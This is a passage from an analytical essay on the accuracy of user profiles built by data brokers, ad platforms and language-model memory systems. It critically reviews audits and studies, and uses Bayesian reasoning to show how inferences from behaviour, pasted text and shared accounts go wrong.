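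On average, 59% of the ads reached men in this age range, with individual companies scoring between 40% and 72%. Such men made up about 26.5% of internet users, so the campaigns did more than twice as well as chance. But this doesn't show that the brokers' labels were accurate, because the software could also have reached men by choosing websites that many men visit.

The other two tests, in late 2016, examined the brokers' labels directly. Pureprofile, a company that pays people to answer surveys, already knew its members' stated age and sex, and often their interests. The researchers matched its members' cookies with those on a data management platform for four weeks, in four English-speaking countries. They then took all the cookies that a broker had labeled "male," for example, and calculated the share that belonged to men, which is the label's precision. They couldn't measure recall,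 because brokers recorded only the attributes they thought a person had, so a missing label could mean either "no" or "don't know."

| Label | Average precision | Base rate | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
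| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The result for sex is surprising, because random guesses should be right about half the time, and the 14 brokers tested on this label scored between 26% and 63%. One possible explanation is that Neumann and colleagues took their base rate from the share of men in the general population, which may have differed from the share in the survey panel. If 60% of the panel members they checked were women, random guesses of "male" would be right 40% of the time, and the brokers would have done slightly better than chance. The evidence that the labels contained very little information is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were worse than random guesses.

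The comparison for men aged 25 to 54 has a similar problem. For most age and gender combinations, the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44. The paper's figures imply that these men make up about 18% of internet users, so a score of 24.4% may be somewhat better than chance.

The label "male" was right 51.4% of the time in households without children, but only 37.2% in households with them. Neumann and colleagues assume that larger households share devices, so a broker attributes one person's browsing to another. This is plausible, but the gap could also arise if most panel members with children were mothers.

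The brokers' scores for interests look much better, partly because the definitions were broad. A person counted as interested in sports if they played, watched or wanted to read about any sport. The base rates came from narrower measures. For travel, the researchers used the share of Australians who held a passport, although planning a single trip within Australia counted as an interest in travel. The true base rate is probably higher than 56%, in which case the brokers added less information than it appears from the table.

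Two brokers had identical scores and sample sizes for sports and travel, so they may have been selling the same data. If so, an advertiser who bought from both would have paid twice for the same guesses. Even without duplication, the extra cost of targeting often outweighed its benefits.

### Evidence since 2019

Some marketers objected that these audiences were too broad, and that targeting works better in specialized markets. In Mi3's *'Marketers are buying this'* (2025), Neumann described a later test with the computer company HP, which wanted to reach business customers. Audiences inferred from signals such as IP addresses and device types did no better than random targeting, and sometimes did worse, while lists of named people with contact details did better. This fits the idea that matching and prediction cause many of the errors, since such lists need less of both.

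Neumann also said in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers* that profiles from many brokers in 2024 showed "no improvement over what we measured eight years ago." The article gives no new accuracy figures, so this is weaker evidence than the published tests, but Neumann has spent years measuring these products. Acxiom's chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, called the company's inferences "informed guesses" in the same article.

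### Better-off people get better profiles

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker again worked on the subject, this time with three other researchers, using five field tests and 15 brokers to find out why accuracy varied so much (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024). According to a summary by Sapiezynski (2024), a co-author, people with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Occupation, race, gender and household arrangements often mattered too, but their effects varied by country.

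The researchers link these differences to how much data people generate. Someone who spends a lot of time online and owns several devices gives brokers more data. The researchers call the lack of data on people with lower incomes a "data desert." Differences between the brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, but they did help explain whom each broker had profiled, because brokers have different partners and sources. The price of the data did not predict its accuracy either, according to Klein in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*.

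Three of the same researchers, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, had already measured this kind of inequality at Experian in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (2022). They checked Experian's data against North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's age and race. They chose 8,930 voters from each of four ethnic groups, with the same mix of ages in each, and sent Experian the names and addresses. They paid $518 for the ages and counted an age as correct if it was within a year of the official one.

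| Group | Correct age | Wrong age | No match | Correct, among those matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% | 75% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% | 69% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that missing records explain only part of the inequality. Hispanic voters were less likely to have a match, and when they did, the age listed was more likely to be wrong. Results were also worse for younger people. Experian had the correct age for 32% of Hispanic voters under 26, compared with 80% of white voters over 57.

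Kaplan and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, sex, ethnicity and local poverty. For a white man of average age in a ZIP code with average poverty, the chance of missing or wrong data was 40%. The model implies about 55% for an otherwise similar Hispanic man. (This is an 83% increase in the odds, although the paper describes it as an 83% higher risk.) In a considerably poorer ZIP code, the white man's risk would rise only to about 42%. A ZIP code is a crude measure of wealth, however, and the 2024 study also looked at people's own incomes.

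The researchers suspect that credit history explains some of these gaps, since people who have never borrowed money leave fewer records with a company like Experian. Their results cover one marketing service in one state, and Experian's marketing data is legally separate from the data it uses for credit decisions. But Venkatadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in Acxiom's coverage of Facebook accounts. Acxiom had data on at least 80% of accounts in 64% of US counties, but in only 14% of counties in the poorest tenth.

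### What uneven errors mean for people who use the data

An average accuracy figure can mislead a client whose customers differ from the average. A charity that wants to reach low-income families will probably get worse data than a luxury car company, even if both buy from the same broker at the same price. Changing brokers may help the charity find more people, but the 2024 study suggests it will do little to make the labels more accurate.

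Discarding uncertain records can make the problem worse. If a client had kept only the people in Kaplan and colleagues' sample whom Experian could match, it would have lost 27% of the Hispanic voters but only 18% of the white voters. A researcher using the remaining records to study health or spending would have too few Hispanic people, and more errors about those who were left. Tucker (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Exclusion* that this problem is general, because the conditions that make people poor can also leave an algorithm with too little data to make any prediction about them.

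How much an error in a profile matters depends on the decision it affects. A person who is missing from an advertising segment may only miss an ad for car seats, and many participants in Rao and colleagues' study were relieved to find errors. But some organizations use broker data to check people's identities. Kaplan and colleagues cite a case in which people could not get a COVID-19 vaccine because a system that relied on Experian failed to verify who they were. The researchers recommend that organizations tell people what data they have used, let them contest it, and offer another way to prove their identity without a penalty.

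## Profiles that language models write from chats, feeds and screens

Advertising platforms and data brokers mostly assign people to ready-made categories, while a language model can process someone's chats, emails or viewing history and write a profile in ordinary sentences. Where a platform might label Nadia "Hiking," a model might write that she is planning a trip to the mountains with her sister. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, people accepted between 76% and 89% of the statements they checked, far more than in the audits of platforms' interest labels. But these studies tested small selections of statements, in one case after heavy filtering, and probably used easier standards. In the only one of the three that measured recall, a model's first ten interests covered 29% of the interests people recognized as their own.

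### From a screenshot to a statement about the user

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds a profile from whatever appears on a person's screen. It takes screenshots when the user types or clicks, and a model that can process images converts them into text describing what was on the screen and what the user did. These *observations* stay close to the facts. From them, a second model infers broader statements about the person's habits, knowledge and preferences, which the paper calls *propositions*.

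Each statement comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a wedding invitation appears on the screen. The statement that the user is invited to a friend's wedding gets 1.0 because the invitation is visible, while the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because nothing on the screen mentions a suit. To get these numbers, the program prompts the model for a rating from 1 to 10. It doesn't use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, because those tend to be too high.

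The program also searches by keyword for stored statements on the same subject as each new one, and a language model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated. The model rewrites similar statements in light of the new evidence and gives the result a new confidence. In the paper's example, one statement is that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and a later one is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Both have a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes," with a confidence of 10.

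This step lets a profile improve as evidence accumulates, but it can also introduce errors. Sending a recipe to a colleague is only weak evidence of regular distraction. The combined statement is stronger than either original, yet it has a higher confidence.

Monteiro and colleagues adapted this design for their tool, which processes exported ChatGPT histories. A cheaper model extracted the observations and a stronger one drew the inferences. To save time, the tool used at most 100 recent conversations per person and at most four messages from each. On average, it produced 554 observations and 411 inferences from 208 messages per person, or about two inferences per message.

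ChatGPT's memory has mostly stored simple facts, such as a user's name or the job they are applying for. An audit of these notes therefore mainly tests how well ChatGPT summarizes what people write, and only partly how well it draws conclusions about them.

### Notes that nobody requested

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original version wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. Two audits suggest that users rarely gave such instructions.

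*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat histories that 80 users obtained under European data protection law and donated to research. Most of the users lived in Europe or the United States. ChatGPT had stored a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them. The researchers found the message that triggered each memory and searched it for words such as "remember," "store" or "forget." Only 84 of the messages (4%) contained such a request, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% of memories on its own.

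Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar test on 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They added phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches so that typing errors would not hide a request. They found requests behind 4.64% of the updates, almost the same result from a larger and very different group of people.

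Both studies identified requests with a list of words, which will miss requests phrased in other ways, such as "from now on, give me recipes in grams." The true share of requested memories may be higher than 4% or 5%. But the researchers would have had to miss about ten requests for every one they found for requested memories to make up half of the total, so the main conclusion probably holds.

When users tell ChatGPT to remember something, they choose what the memory is about. Most of the memories in these audits were saved without such a request, though they may still be correct.

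Both audits cover a version of memory that OpenAI has since replaced. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past chats at once. On June 4, 2026, it began to introduce a system built entirely on this process, in which users see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. In a blog post that day, Reece (2026) pointed out that memory in tools such as Codex is fairly transparent because it is kept in text files. By contrast, Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT no longer showed individual memories by default, and its data export no longer seemed to include them. Researchers would therefore struggle to repeat either audit on the current system.

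OpenAI evaluates the new memory on whether ChatGPT recalls useful context, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information up to date. A system could do well on all three and still store conclusions that users would reject.

### Why a grounded note can be wrong

In their abstract, Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as "directly grounded in user context," but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The average fell to 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, and was 63% when they included the rest of the conversation.

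Some of the increase is expected, because a longer text contains more words that could match by chance. Word overlap is also a poor measure of meaning. If a user wrote "I like Nirvana," the false memory "User dislikes Nirvana" would share almost as many words with the message as the true one.

The same researchers also ran a better test, in which the language model GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some low-rated memories may have been supported by uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. On this evidence, ChatGPT's memories usually stayed close to the text of the chats.

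A memory can be true of the user even if the chat only weakly supports it. In one case, someone wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since people also look for music on behalf of others, but the memory may well be right. A memory can also match the chat and still be false. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT stored passing symptoms as if they were lasting conditions, so a note about a cough could match what the user wrote and be false two weeks later.

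The problem is greatest for statements about what people want. About half of the memories in the study by Dash and colleagues (52%) described a mental state, and nearly three-quarters of those described a desire, which includes preferences and goals. Inferring a person's wishes from a request for help is harder than copying a name or occupation from a chat, and those wishes may change once the task is done. The researchers compared the memories with the chats, not with the users' own opinions, so their study does not measure how accurately the memories describe what users want.

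### How often people agree with the statements

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to let the tool process their histories and then rate some of its inferences on a five-point scale. The users agreed that 166 of 215 inferences (77.2%) were accurate, were neutral about 7.0%, and disagreed with the remaining 16% or so. Some of the errors came from text about other people or from tasks that did not reflect the user's own interests.

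Participants rated 215 of the 7,395 inferences the tool had generated, or about 3%, and these were not a random sample. Each person first explored their profile for about 15 minutes and picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. The tool then added the inference it ranked as most sensitive among those left in each category.

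This selection could have raised or lowered the score. An inference might stand out because it is impressively right or because it is absurd. Sensitive inferences are probably more speculative than average, which would lower the score, but some only repeat what people had disclosed about their health or family. The 77.2% therefore reasonably describes the inferences participants saw, but it is not a reliable estimate for the thousands they did not rate. It also applies only to the researchers' tool, not to any profile that OpenAI holds.

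Shaikh and colleagues obtained similar figures from other kinds of data. In their larger study, 18 people ran the program on their last 200 emails, and each judged whether ten of its statements were accurate. They accepted 76%. In a smaller study, five people let the program observe their screens for five days and accepted 79% of the statements they checked. These five were acquaintances of the researchers or people those acquaintances knew, since few strangers would agree to install such a program.

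It is easy to write accurate statements about someone. The researchers point out that a program could score well by reporting that the user is using a computer. One participant accepted a statement about where they worked but wondered what was special about it. A participant also marked "aware of the risks associated with investing" as correct, but that is true of most adults, so it reveals little about this person.

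The researchers removed parts of the program to test how much they mattered. One version could not search its older statements, and another could neither search nor revise them. Participants accepted 73% and 74% of these versions' statements, not significantly different from 76% for the full program. But when they compared sets of statements from different versions, they preferred the full program's 62% of the time, against 46% and 42% for the simpler versions. Participants evidently valued something the accuracy figure did not measure, perhaps how specific or informative the statements were.

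None of these studies mixed in statements that the program had written about someone else as a control, so it is unclear how much the programs had learned about each person. A score of 76% would be impressive if people accepted only 20% of a stranger's profile, but if they accepted 65%, most of the apparent accuracy would come from statements that fit almost anyone.

### What the confidence scores are worth

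An assistant could cope with some errors if it knew which statements were doubtful. Shaikh and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of statements, pᵢ is the confidence in a statement, and yᵢ is 1 if the participant accepted it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A statement with 0.8 confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

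The full program scored 0.17 in the email study, compared with 0.36 for the version that could not search its older statements. The researchers describe the full program's score as good calibration, but it is hardly better than the program would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, the average acceptance rate. That score would have been 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18.

The program's confidence numbers were worse in the screen study, where they scored 0.28 (lower is better). Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and giving every statement the average rate of 0.79 would have scored about 0.17, so a developer would have done better to ignore the program's numbers than to take them at face value.

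The scores may still rank statements decently. Most of the error came from underconfidence, meaning that statements were right more often than their scores implied. In the email study, participants accepted every statement that had the highest possible confidence. A developer could correct for the underconfidence by collecting users' ratings and adjusting the scale. For instance, if people accept 70% of the statements with a confidence of 0.4, the program could treat 0.4 as 0.7.

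Shaikh and colleagues argue that underconfidence is better than overconfidence, because an overconfident program might act on a false belief about the user. Their program was sometimes overconfident. For example, when one participant received a phishing email, the program treated the email's contents as the participant's interests and gave the resulting statement fairly high confidence.

### Accurate but unwanted

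People did not want a system to hold some of the correct statements about them. Monteiro and colleagues asked participants whether it would be valuable for the system to know each inference, and participants said no for 23 of the 166 accurate ones (14%). One participant agreed with an inference about how she planned things but could not see how it would be useful to a system. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and did not think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

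Participants were also uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences, including ones about gender identity and unpublished research. Correcting errors in the profile would not help with these.

Excluding the 23 accurate inferences that participants did not find valuable lowers the share of usable inferences from 77% to 67%. The drop could be smaller for a typical profile, since the researchers deliberately included the most sensitive inferences. But Shaikh and colleagues saw similar reactions without selecting for sensitivity. Their program had a filter to keep out private information, yet participants in the email study still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy preferences. One participant, commenting on the program's blunt style, said a statement was "not wrong per se," but felt strange to see in writing. A participant in the screen study wanted to hide even true statements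 about their abilities.

An accuracy score counts all of these as successes, but whether they are depends on what the profile is for. A blunt remark about a user's weaknesses might help an assistant make better suggestions, as Shaikh and colleagues argue, even if the user would rather not read it.

### Interests on Instagram and Facebook

The largest set of ratings comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes interest profiles for Instagram and Facebook users. A language model proposes interests based on a person's recent activity. The system then searches the person's history for events that support each interest, such as videos they watched, and discards interests with fewer than three such events. It merges duplicates, removes entries that break Meta's policies and ranks the rest. Users see only the top part of the list, on pages such as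 Instagram's "Your Algorithm."

Meta had 393 users rate 7,261 displayed interests, or about 18 each. They rated about 88.5% as accurate and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The last column below shows each reason as a share of all rated interests.

| Reason for rejecting an interest | Share of rejections | Share of all rated interests |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed the content without personal interest | 41% | 4.7% |
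| The interest was temporary | 29% | 3.3% |
| No personal interest | 21% | 2.4% |
| Other | 9% | 1.0% |

In the two most common cases, the system had usually found something real, since the person had watched the videos or had cared about the subject for a while. Making the filter require more events would remove guesses with little evidence behind them. But if Nadia watches a dozen toddler videos with her sister's child, the system will still find far more than three events to support an interest in toddlers.

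Guo and colleagues also measured what the profiles missed. To list each person's real interests, they asked users to confirm the interests that the system proposed and add any it had left out. They then compared three generators, the models that propose interests, before any filtering. A language model judged whether each proposed interest matched one on the user's list. The last column shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for the whole profile.

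| Generator | Precision, first ten interests | Recall, first ten interests | F1, whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's earlier generator | 57% | 13% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 26% | 0.71 |
| Meta's new generator | 81% | 29% | 0.55 |

About eight of the new generator's first ten interests were correct, but those eight covered only 29% of the person's list. Most of the shortfall is due to the limit of ten. These figures imply that a typical list has about 28 entries, so even ten correct interests would cover only about 36% of it. True recall is probably lower than 29%, because people's own lists are incomplete.

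Recall also depends heavily on the list researchers compare the profiles with. In another of Meta's tests, which used a different list, whole profiles had a precision of about 65% and a recall of only 11%.

### Better models or shorter lists?

Meta's 88.5% is much higher than the 38.6% that Caravaca and colleagues found for Facebook's advertising interests, partly because the standards differ. People will probably call an interest accurate more readily than they will give it four stars. Counting every rating above one star raises the older figure to 70.5%.

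The length of the list matters too. Meta's users rated about 18 interests each, while the older Facebook profiles typically had hundreds. By the same lenient standard, the older study's list of 25 browsing topics, which required no large language model, would have scored 80.6%, only about eight points below Meta's result. Those topics were broad, but the comparison shows that a short list can score well.

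Guo and colleagues tested a filter that kept only interests supported by at least three events. Without it, 69.9% of the interests in a profile matched a reference list (precision), and the profile covered 46.2% of that list (recall). With the filter, precision rose to 77.4% and recall fell to 28.7%. Assuming each interest matched at most one entry on the list, the filter removed about 44% of the interests, and about 60% of those were correct. A language model wrote the reference list, so these figures are better evidence of how filtering changes a profile than of how accurate the profile is.

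This kind of filtering suits a page that people will read, where they are more likely to notice a wrong label than a missing one, but it suits an assistant less well if a request depends on the missing interest.

But better generators also explain part of the improvement. In the main comparison, Meta's earlier and new generators each produced ten interests, which the same judge scored by the same method. Precision rose from 57% with the earlier generator to 81% with the new one, and recall more than doubled. A stricter filter could not have raised both, because it raises precision but lowers recall. However, Meta had trained the new generator specifically to produce a good first ten interests, and on whole profiles it did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more expensive general-purpose model.

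This is evidence that newer generators are better than an older one at Meta, but weaker evidence that language models beat the methods behind traditional advertising profiles. To test that, researchers would need the same people to rate equally long lists from both, without knowing which was which.

The other studies also show no clear gain from stronger models. Shaikh and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and participants accepted 76% to 79% of the statements. Monteiro and colleagues used the much more capable GPT-5.1 and got 77%. Monteiro's group deliberately tested more sensitive inferences, so the comparison may hide some progress. Or the information in people's chats and emails may limit accuracy more than the model does.

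Another Meta study, *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can keep track of the evidence for a user's interests. The researchers gave eleven models lists of items that users had liked, watched or skipped, and asked them to name each user's interests and cite the items that supported them. They checked whether there was enough evidence for each interest and whether the models had missed any interests. To protect privacy, they built each artificial user in their main dataset from the mixed histories of at least ten real people with similar interests.

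The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had trouble counting different kinds of activity and connecting them to the right interest. This supports Meta's decision to check the evidence in a separate step instead of relying on the model that proposed the interest. Unlike Meta's 88.5% figure, the benchmark also measures whether an interest is specific enough to identify the items behind it, so a model cannot do well on every measure by writing "music" for everyone.

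Fostiropoulos and colleagues also tried their measures on 593 real users they had surveyed. The results correlated with the survey at 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Checking evidence is therefore a fairly good way to compare models when asking users is impractical. But it cannot replace asking them, because a model that counted every view correctly would still make the most common error in Meta's review, which was listing things people had watched but weren't interested in.

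## Errors from reading the wrong thing into behavior

A system can correctly record everything a person does and still misjudge their preferences, because most acts have several possible causes. In Meta's review of its interest profiles, people most often rejected an interest because they had viewed the content without caring about it. Similar errors occur when a system treats one request as a habit, attributes someone else's words to the user, or mixes up people who share an account. Requiring more evidence removes many of these errors, but it also removes real interests, and it fails when all the evidence comes from the same misleading cause.

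### Seeing taken for liking

*Personalized Advertising and Privacy Are Not at Odds* (Satterfield, 2020), which gives Facebook's public account of how it personalizes ads, emphasizes deliberate acts such as liking a post. In *Analyzing the Impact and Accuracy of Facebook Activity on Facebook's Ad-Interest Inference Process* (2022), Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das tested experimentally what else could add an interest to a profile.

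NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* describes an experiment in which researchers created 14 Facebook accounts, controlled what each one did, and tracked the interests Facebook assigned to it. An ordinary profile builds up over years, so it is hard to tell which activity produced which interest. The new accounts had no history, so when an interest appeared after a planned activity, the researchers could be fairly confident the activity had caused it.

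Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to infer an interest in the page's subject. Across the 14 accounts, the researchers found 33.22% of the assigned interests inaccurate or irrelevant. Search Engine Land's *Facebook ads ‘Interest Categories’ may be up to 33% inaccurate* describes the accounts as only viewing or scrolling, but the study's abstract mentions "numerous planned activities," so 33.22% is not the error rate for scrolling alone.

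Some of the errors came from more deliberate acts. Marketing Brew reports that a negative comment on a Harry Potter page led Facebook to assign the commenter interests in Harry Potter and the actor Daniel Radcliffe. Ignoring passive signals such as scrolling would not prevent this error, because the user chose to comment and Facebook apparently disregarded the comment's content.

In the same North Carolina State study, mentioned earlier, 146 real users rejected a similar share of their own Facebook interests (29%), but the two figures measure different things. The researchers could only compare a made-up account's labels with what they had made it do, while the real users could compare theirs with their own preferences. Search Engine Land points out that it is unclear what counted as "of interest," and that all 146 users came from Mechanical Turk. Facebook may also have needed less evidence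 to label a new account, about which it knew almost nothing. The experiment is good evidence that scrolling can create a label, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong labels in ordinary profiles came from scrolling.

Video feeds have the same problem with viewing time. Fostiropoulos and colleagues note that a long view may mean only that someone was distracted or that the next video played automatically. People also skip videos on subjects they like when they are in the wrong mood or have seen too many similar videos.

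### How far one signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | interested) / P(signal | not interested)

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing the signal if the person is interested divided by the probability of seeing it if they are not.

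Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of users are interested in toddler videos. When such a video appears, interested users watch it to the end 60% of the time and other users do so 30% of the time. One full view therefore doubles the odds that Nadia is interested, from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 18%. A system that adds "toddlers" to users' profiles on this evidence will be wrong more than four times out of five.

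A more telling act should change the estimate more. If interested users are 30 times as likely as others to follow a page about toddlers, one follow raises the probability that a user is interested from 10% to 77%. The size of the change depends on this ratio, not on how common the act is among interested people. Nearly everyone who loves a subject sometimes scrolls through a page about it, but many other people do too, so scrolling should change the estimate very little.

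Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Video views are independent in this sense if, among people with the same level of interest, those who watched one video are no more likely than the others to watch the next. If Nadia watches ten toddler videos and the views are independent, the system can double the odds ten times. The odds become 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 99%.

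But Nadia's sister is visiting with a two-year-old, who chose all ten videos. Suppose that 5% of uninterested people have a toddler visiting in any given week, that these hosts are as likely as interested people to play ten videos, and that nobody else plays so many. Out of every 1,000 users, 100 are interested and 45 are uninterested hosts, so the probability that Nadia is interested is 100 / 145, or 69%, instead of 99%.

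Ten more videos during the visit would leave the estimate at 69% if both groups were equally likely to play them. A single video watched after the child has gone home would raise it to 82%, using the original likelihood ratio of 2, because the visit can no longer explain it. A system that weighs repeated behavior should therefore count the separate occasions the behavior comes from, as well as how often it occurred.

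A feed can cause several of the views used to infer a user's interests. If Nadia pauses on one toddler video and the feed responds by showing her fifty more, she will probably watch some of them. Those views partly result from the feed's earlier guess that she was interested, so they are not entirely new evidence that she is.

### One request taken for a habit

In Monteiro and colleagues' study of inferences from ChatGPT histories, one participant found that the tool had treated a single request as an ongoing pattern of behavior. She wanted to be able to reply that it was wrong: "I only asked you one time."

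A request is usually good evidence of what someone wanted at that moment, but it is a mistake to infer a habit from a single request. If a chatbot helps Nadia write one complaint to an airline, it has little reason to conclude that she often complains. Chat histories make this mistake easy because they contain the times someone asked for help and leave out nearly all the times they didn't.

A system can also record a habit that a person doesn't have by leaving out a condition when it summarizes. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with short essays about invented people. Each essay includes a rule that someone does something only under a certain condition, such as drawing maps only after a negotiation. The system stores the details it selects as important, then answers whether the person would do the activity in a particular situation. If the stored note mentions only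 that the person draws maps, the system will tend to answer yes every time. An easier version of the test puts the whole rule in one sentence, and a harder version spreads it over three sentences in different parts of the essay.

For Nadia, the same omission would turn "watches cartoons when her niece visits" into "watches cartoons." The original record was correct and the shorter note is loosely true, but an assistant that relies on the shorter note may suggest cartoons when she is alone.

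Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems on this and other kinds of task. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system, or retrieving more notes for each question, helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Retrieving more notes cannot recover a condition that the system never stored.

### Someone else's words taken for the user's

People paste all kinds of text into chatbots, including emails they have received, articles and other people's essays. A tool can mistake details in this text for facts about the user, as two more participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found. One had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the tool mistook a specific detail in it for a fact about the applicant. The tool got the other participant's name wrong because it drew on unrelated content.

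The job description is some evidence about the applicant, since someone who applies for a job that requires Portuguese is more likely than average to speak it. But applicants often lack some of the listed requirements, so the description is much stronger evidence that the user wants the job than that they speak Portuguese. The wrong name is a simpler mistake, since a name in a document is only weak evidence about the person who pasted it.

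Errors like these bothered people more than accurate inferences did. Participants were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the inferences they rated as inaccurate (22 of the 215 inferences overall), but with only 9% of the accurate ones. The paper gives one example each of the job description, the wrong name and the one-time request, but doesn't count how often each type occurred.

A system can also store each fact under the right person and then use a fact about the wrong one. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, studied an assistant that completes messages such as "the standup with Alex is at." The assistant searches its memory for relevant facts and adds them to the language model's prompt. If the user knows two people called Alex, the prompt may contain meeting times for both.

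One study tested 1,200 unfinished messages on artificial data. The reference memory system gave 145 of the prompts (12%) the requested kind of fact about the wrong person, someone with the same first name. All of these errors were among the 223 messages with an ambiguous name, an error rate of 65% for those messages. In 94 of the 145, the correct fact was at the top of the list and the wrong person's fact was further down, so a developer who checked only the top result would have missed most of the errors. In a further test, two language models repeated errors from the prompt in their own text.

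The researchers had deliberately included people with the same first name, so 12% is not an estimate for ordinary use. They reduced the errors by estimating which person the user meant from the message's recipient, the recipient's connections, and the people mentioned recently. But on a public collection of long conversations, this method needed other information, such as a surname or an account number, to tell apart two speakers whose names were written identically.

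### Several people behind one account

When people share an account, a system can interpret every act correctly and still produce a profile that describes no single user. Suppose Nadia and her sister share a tablet for a month. Nadia watches gardening videos and her sister watches boxing. A profile that lists both interests matches the tablet's viewing history, but half of it is wrong for each sister.

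More viewing data doesn't correct this error, because each evening of boxing makes the label look better supported. The views are also spread over many separate occasions, so the test that exposed the toddler's visit wouldn't catch them. The system needs evidence about who is using the tablet. Separate logins would provide it, and a sharp change in viewing at the same time every evening might be a hint.

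The evidence on how much sharing devices or accounts matters is mostly indirect. For example, data brokers' "male" label is less accurate in households with children. An AI assistant may have even more trouble than a broker, because it can store a daughter's homework and her father's medication as facts about one user.

### Requiring more evidence

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents personalize their responses. It needed detailed profiles of 200 users, which were based on ambiguous behavior recorded in more than a million events. The records listed what each user had done with posts described by hashtags, but contained nothing the users had said about themselves. About 64% of the events were skips, and only about 5% were explicit acts such as liking or saving a post.

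The procedure never infers anything from a single skip, but it may record a dislike if a user skips many similar posts within a short time. For each of the other events, a language model proposes up to three preferences that could explain it, each with a confidence score. The procedure deliberately produces too many explanations at this stage. If Nadia saved a post about a mountain hut, for example, the candidates might be hiking, photography and cheap places to stay.

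It then merges similar candidates and looks for support in the rest of the user's history. Each explicit act that supports a candidate adds one point, and each passive signal, such as a long view, adds half a point. Contradictory behavior weakens the candidate. To enter the profile as a long-term preference, a candidate needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is passive. A short-term intention, such as planning a trip, needs 3. A candidate also needs an initial confidence of at least 0.75, or 0.55 if it is a dislike.

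Considering several explanations is better than assigning a label immediately. If Nadia later saves posts about trails and never about photography, hiking gains support over photography. But the points are just added together, so fifty views that result from one week's visit, or from one prediction by the feed, count the same as fifty unrelated ones.

Jiang and colleagues do consider such causes later, when they link preferences to deeper motives. The model then has to assess whether a trend, a passing mood, habitual scrolling or "algorithmic exposure" explains the behavior better than the motive does. The researchers also insert decoy preferences to catch a model that accepts links too easily. For each motive they keep, they store the number of days its evidence covers, which could help someone notice that all the evidence came from one week.

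These checks cannot detect whether the evidence came from one person. Each of the 200 users is an artificial user created by Fostiropoulos and colleagues from a mixture of about ten people. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote profiles from these mixtures, each with a name, a career, personality traits and a writing style. The finished test questions later passed an average of 96.6% of GPT-5.5's own quality checks. A profile can evidently seem coherent even when its evidence comes from several people, although a family would usually be harder to blend into one profile than ten people with the same interests.

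### What the thresholds miss

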